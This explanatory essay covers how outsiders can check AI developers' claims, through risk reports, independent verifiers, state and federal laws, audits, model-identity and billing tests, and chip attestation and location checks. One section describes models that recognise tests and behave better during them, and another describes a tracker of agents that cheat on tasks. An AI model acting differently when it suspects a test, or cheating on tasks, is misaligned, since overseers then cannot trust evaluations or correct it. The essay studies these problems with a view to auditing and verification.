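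Admissions of failure are more credible than reassurance. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters), which affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured because the company had volunteered alarming facts, provided it had not left out the worst ones. That proviso is important because a company can admit to several moderate failures to look candid about everything.

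Giving an outsider access can be a better signal, depending on the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. A favourable review is weaker evidence when the company has a veto, because nobody would see the reviews it blocked. For the system card of Mythos 5.1, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

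The November terms were stricter. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. A developer with damaging evidence has more reason to refuse such terms, so accepting them is some evidence that a developer has none.

### When few buyers understand the certificate

In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a truthful certificate helps the reliable firm only if enough users understand it. The model also predicts how the two firms would divide the market. Suppose reliability is worth *v* = 10 to a user, the reliable system's slowness lowers its value to the user by *ℓ* = 2, and supplying that system costs the firm *c* = 3 more per user. Users also favour one firm or the other for unrelated reasons, such as a familiar interface, and *t* = 2 measures the strength of these preferences.

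As before, the average user perceives an advantage of Δ = *λv* − *ℓ*, where *λ* is the fraction of users who understand the certificate. When both firms set their most profitable prices, the reliable firm's market share is (3*t* + Δ − *c*)/(6*t*).

| | 30% understand | 80% understand |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived advantage | 1 | 6 |
| Price of reliable system | 4.33 | 6.00 |
| Price of unreliable system | 2.67 | 1.00 |
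| Reliable firm's market share | 33% | 75% |
| Reliable firm's profit | 0.44 | 2.25 |

The profits are per user in the whole market, before development and certification costs. In both columns, the reliable system is really worth 5 more per user than the unreliable one, after the extra cost of supplying it (10 − 2 − 3 = 5).

If both firms sold the unreliable system, each would earn 1. With 30% of users understanding the certificate, a firm that switched to the reliable system would therefore lose money even if development and certification were free. With 80%, switching is profitable as long as those costs are below 1.25. The break-even point is 50% if development and certification are free, and higher otherwise. Liability can substitute for users' understanding. At 30%, switching would become profitable, before those costs, if an unreliable system exposed its seller to more than 2 per user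 in extra damages.

A hospital's purchasing department, or a software company choosing which model to build into its app, can read and understand the certificate on behalf of thousands of people. Buyers like these are probably the best hope of raising *λ*.

### Reputation and public records

In the 2011 laboratory market, sellers undertreated buyers just as often when buyers could remember how each seller had treated them as when they could not. Zhang and colleagues left reputation out of their model partly for a similar reason: AI users often get no clear feedback, even after using a system many times.

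Public records can reveal more than a customer's own experience because they pool tests that no single customer would run. Suppose a public tracker gives AI agents the same tasks and records how often they cheat. One company's agent cheats in 1% of runs, while another company's two agents cheat in 8% and 60%. A customer might use an agent for months without discovering a difference this large.

A company's name can also be a poor guide, since one of the second company's agents in this example cheats 7.5 times as often as the other. Developers replace their models every few months, so a record of past behaviour soon describes a product that few people still use. A tracker has to keep testing, and it has to keep changing its scenarios so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

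The risk of a rare catastrophe is much harder to judge from a developer's record. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The careful developer has a 95% chance of going five years without an accident, and the careless one has a 90% chance. An observer who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless would put the chance that it is careful at 51% after five years without an accident. The record becomes informative only after a catastrophe has happened. Near misses are more frequent and would be more informative, but outsiders usually learn of them only if the developer reports them.

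### Certifying the company or the product

A certifier can examine things that never appear in a public record, such as internal procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, including who is responsible for risks and how the organisation assesses them and corrects problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The standard sets no maximum error rate or level of danger for a model, so a company can follow it carefully and still sell an unreliable product. A certificate for a product would have to state what the product does, how often it fails and under what conditions.

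The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk AI system that follows it, such as one for screening job applicants, legally counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers. For most high-risk systems, though, the provider checks compliance itself, without an outside certifier.

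The standards were originally due in April 2025, but a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public consultation only that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest, largely because the standards were not ready. Like ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18286 mainly covers how a provider organises its work.

### Licensed private verifiers

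Many American proposals would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs). The nonprofit Fathom promotes a design, described in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, in which government sets safety outcomes, licensed private bodies compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them, and developers choose whether to take part. Supporters argue that government agencies understand the technology less well than the companies do and write rules too slowly.

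*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes encouraging developers to get certified by protecting certified developers from tort claims over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. This could work well if certification required every worthwhile precaution, but certified developers would have less reason to guard against misuse that the certifier had not anticipated. Zhang and colleagues expect certification combined with reduced liability to outperform either one alone when buyers understand little and firms have weak incentives, but their model assumes that certificates are truthful. If careless developers could also be certified, the policy would reduce liability without helping buyers identify careful developers.

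California considered a liability shield of this kind in SB 813, which failed this year. Connecticut chose something weaker, a pilot in section 33 of SB 5, an act on online safety. FPF's *SB 5 in Five* confirms that the governor has signed the act. According to the legislature's research office, OLR (2026), the state can approve up to five IVOs, and the pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030. A developer sued over injury or property damage can use its certificate as evidence if the claim concerns a risk that the certificate covers, unless the developer acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make required corrections. The certificate does not protect the developer from enforcement by the state.

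Connecticut departs from Fathom's design by having each IVO propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, for the state to approve or reject. This lets the state compare several approaches, but an IVO could also attract customers by proposing an easier standard. The state can withdraw approval if a serious flaw in an IVO's methods lets a certified model cause the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, but that penalty comes too late for rare catastrophes.

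Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act combined model cards, audits and incident reports with uniform national rules meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version still relies on IVOs but leaves stronger state laws in place. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so an IVO might mainly check whether a developer follows its own plan.

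### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Audits may happen sooner than any of these laws would require. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that an auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to please that developer. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk.

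The best evidence for this objection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. Roughly half continued to hire and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and measured some of the pollution again to check their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

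Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when in fact 59% did. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, so honest audits seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them.

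The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions or rerun a test on a model, but it cannot directly measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Refusing payment only partly frees an auditor from dependence on the company it audits. METR did its work on Mythos 5.1 unpaid, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to see anything.

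Letting developers choose their auditors makes certificates less reliable even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five IVOs has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model. A developer that can try all five and publish only the best result has a 67% chance of getting that model certified. Requiring developers to report every audit they begin would largely solve this problem, and would be much easier to introduce than assigning auditors at random.

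### Models that suspect a test

Even an independent auditor may measure the wrong thing, because some models can recognise a test and might behave better during it than in ordinary use. Similarly, a garage that recognised undercover customers could treat them honestly and cheat everybody else. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

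There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it suspects a test, though it does not necessarily do so. For the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. Audits that include this kind of experiment give better evidence than audits that only count failures, but they require access to the model's internals.

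More realistic tests help until models learn to recognise those too. Auditors could also examine logs of a model's ordinary work, where there is no test to detect. They would then need a way to verify that the logs are complete and come from the model the developer sells.

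## Checking claims directly, from model identity to computing hardware

A developer's assurance that its logs are complete is another credence claim. Verification lets outsiders check such claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, is an early statement of this idea. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments, so verification does not require certainty. It also acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified.

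How hard a claim is to verify depends mostly on what it is about. Claims about what a provider delivered, such as which model answered a question, are the easiest to verify because the customer has the model's output. Claims about how a developer made a model are harder because the evidence is in the developer's data centres. Claims about how a model will behave are the hardest because most of that behaviour has not happened yet.

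### Which model answered

A customer who pays for a large model might get a smaller one, or a "quantised" copy that stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin showed how to detect this from the answers alone. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Two sets from the same model will also differ somewhat, because language models choose their words partly at random. The tester therefore pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference for each split. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the provider is probably serving something else.

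With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a 77% chance of catching a typical alteration. In summer 2024, Gao and her colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 did not match the models Meta had published. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would have flagged only one or two services if all 31 had matched, so chance does not explain the result. But the mismatches were not necessarily fraud, because a provider can also change a model's answers by adjusting how randomly it picks words or through a software error.

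Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, warn that instructions a provider adds to every prompt can change a model's text so much that an honest provider fails a test of which model it is running. Their own test instead checks which tools an agent calls, such as whether it searches the web or runs a program. They report that these choices depend much less on the provider's set-up than the text does.

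Providers can also substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. If they do so 5% of the time, 60 prompts have a 95% chance of producing at least one substituted answer, but a few odd answers barely change the average. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. This can distinguish partial substitution from a change of settings, which shifts all the answers slightly instead of making a few stand out.

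A dishonest provider might recognise a test and serve the real model until the test ends. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it resembles ordinary use, taking only one answer per prompt from the provider. The tester ranks that answer among many from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from top to bottom over many prompts.

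All these tests need something to compare the provider with. Anyone can download Llama's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but only OpenAI has the weights of its flagship models. A customer can compare a reseller with OpenAI's own service, but has no independent copy to check OpenAI against.

Even a perfect test would give buyers only verifiability in the economic sense, which alone did not reduce undertreatment in the 2011 experiment. The test could show that a small model answered a question about drug interactions, but not whether the question needed a large one.

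### How much text the customer pays for

Most providers charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and the customer sees only the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for four tokens instead of two.

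One remedy for overcharging by the token is to make the provider disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, since an unusual way of splitting the text into tokens would then look suspicious. This makes overcharging more difficult, because finding the most profitable split that still looks plausible is computationally hard. But it can still be profitable, since Artola Velasco and colleagues built a shortcut that finds plausible splits with more tokens and brings in more extra revenue than it costs to run.

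They propose charging by the character instead of by the token. If "Dam" costs less as one token than "D", "a" and "m" cost as three, the provider gains by reporting three tokens when the model produced one. If "Dam" costs more, the provider gains by reporting one token when the model produced three. Only a price equal to the sum of the three removes both incentives to misreport. If every character costs the same, the customer pays for eight characters when the model writes "Damascus", however the provider says the model split the word.

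Honest providers need not lose money by switching from per-token to per-character pricing. If tokens average four characters, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters, and average revenue stays the same. Long tokens become more profitable than short ones, because each token costs about the same to generate.

Pricing by character works only for text that customers can see. Many models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers who pay for that reasoning cannot count its characters. Pricing by character also does not stop a provider from making its model wordier, which is a form of overtreatment.

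### How the developer made the model

A government that limits large training runs, or requires developers to declare them, needs to know whether developers are complying. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out:

1. Each AI chip occasionally logs a snapshot of the weights in its memory. To protect secrets, it can store a fingerprint, a short code that would change if the weights did and that does not reveal them.
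2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their logs, and ask the developer which recorded run each snapshot came from. A snapshot that matches no record suggests an undeclared run.
4. Inspectors recompute parts of the recorded run, starting from one saved copy of the weights and checking that they arrive close to the next. This makes it hard to invent a harmless record for a forbidden run.
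5. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors do not know about.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If 1% of chips hold evidence of a violation, each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of holding none. The chance that 300 chips all hold none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so checking 300 finds a violation with about 95% probability. This is true whether the developer has 30,000 chips or three million. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips with evidence. If that share is 0.1%, inspectors need to check about 3,000.

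Similar arithmetic applies to recomputation. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and the developer faked 50 of them. Recomputing 60 segments at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake and takes about 6% of the original computation. If the developer faked only one segment, the same check has a 6% chance of finding it.

Shavit's full scheme is still a proposal, but parts of it exist as research prototypes. In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested ways of checking training records on small language models.

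### Signed reports from chips

Shavit's inspectors have to trust the chip's log. Attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report about the software it is running, can give them some reason to. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip sends back that number and a fingerprint of its software, signed with the key. The signature shows that the reply came from a genuine chip, the random number shows that the reply is new, and the fingerprint shows whether the software is an approved version.

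Apple has used this technology since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends data only to servers that attest to running software Apple has published for outside inspection. A similar system could attest to a fingerprint of a model's weights, which would let customers check a proprietary model without seeing it.

More ambitious designs would let chips prove compliance with rules that change over time. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a tamper-resistant enclosure houses a separate processor that monitors how an AI chip is used. The processor's design would be open to inspection so that rival governments could trust it.

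*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report from the same year by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends against relying on any one device. It describes six largely independent layers, including security features inside chips, monitoring equipment attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. Much of the necessary equipment still needs to be developed and tested against determined attackers.

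### Where a chip is

Location checks are closer to wide use, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit there is roughly 100 km. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip also has to sign the reply, or another computer near the server could answer for it.

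Location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Georgetown University Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart but good enough to catch most smuggling. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal sent from Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return.

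Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool now monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

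A location check does not reveal who is using a chip, so it would not flag a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet. Partly for this reason, the US Commerce Department issued rules in November that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, but the bill is not yet law. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congress was considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence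 bill in November, and negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, which could be location signals or merely periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. This is a serious weakness because the sampling arithmetic works only if the owner cannot predict or influence which chips inspectors see.

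The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool also makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for cooperative customers. It is much less certain whether the checks would hold up against smugglers.

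### Tampering, secrecy, old chips and hidden ones

Owners physically possess their chips and may be able to tamper with them. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. They showed that the stolen keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's chips. Someone with a chip's key could make the chip appear to run approved software, or have a computer in Singapore respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

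Manufacturers can reduce this risk by giving each chip its own key, cancelling keys they know to be stolen and adding seals that show when somebody has opened the equipment. A smuggler with 10,000 chips might then have to break into each one. That could deter a trading company, but probably not a government with a large budget and years to work on it.

Developers also worry that inspectors will steal their secrets, and chip owners worry that governments will gain a means of surveillance or a remote off switch. Fingerprints help with the first concern, as does having inspectors recompute training on machines that both sides control. The second concern is more political. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act left out consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. But Foster plans another bill next year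 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the licence would be verified before a chip could connect. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to fear that location checks will lead to stronger controls.

Software updates can add location checks to some chips already sold, but smugglers will not install them voluntarily. According to Voltgrid News, the attestation that Fleet Intelligence relies on works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. This problem should shrink with time. If the world's total AI computing power doubles every year, the chips in use today will supply at most an eighth of it in three years. An eighth could still be enough for a dangerous training run, particularly if better methods reduce the computing power that training requires.

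Inspectors also cannot sample chips they do not know exist. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Tracking new chips from the factory would help, since few factories can make the most advanced ones. Very large data centres are hard to conceal because 100,000 AI chips draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand chips need only one or two megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could use without attracting attention. Whistleblowers may be the best chance of finding a secret project of that size.

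### A verified model can still be unsafe

Verification could fix one weakness of test-based certificates. A developer might give an auditor a cautious model and sell customers a different one. If the auditor records a fingerprint of the weights and the developer's servers attest to the same fingerprint, customers know they are using the model the auditor tested. They still do not know how it will respond to prompts the auditor never tried. Its behaviour also depends on the instructions and tools it receives, so the same weights may be harmless in a customer-service chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can run programs.

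Computation is an even less direct guide to safety. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, so they are a reasonable place to look for danger. But if better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, then after two years a developer could match today's largest models with a ninth of the computation, and stay below a limit that would have prevented it from training such a model today.

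Inspectors could therefore prove that a developer used only the computation it declared and sold the same model it tested. But that model could still help someone make a biological weapon if given a prompt that no tester had thought of.
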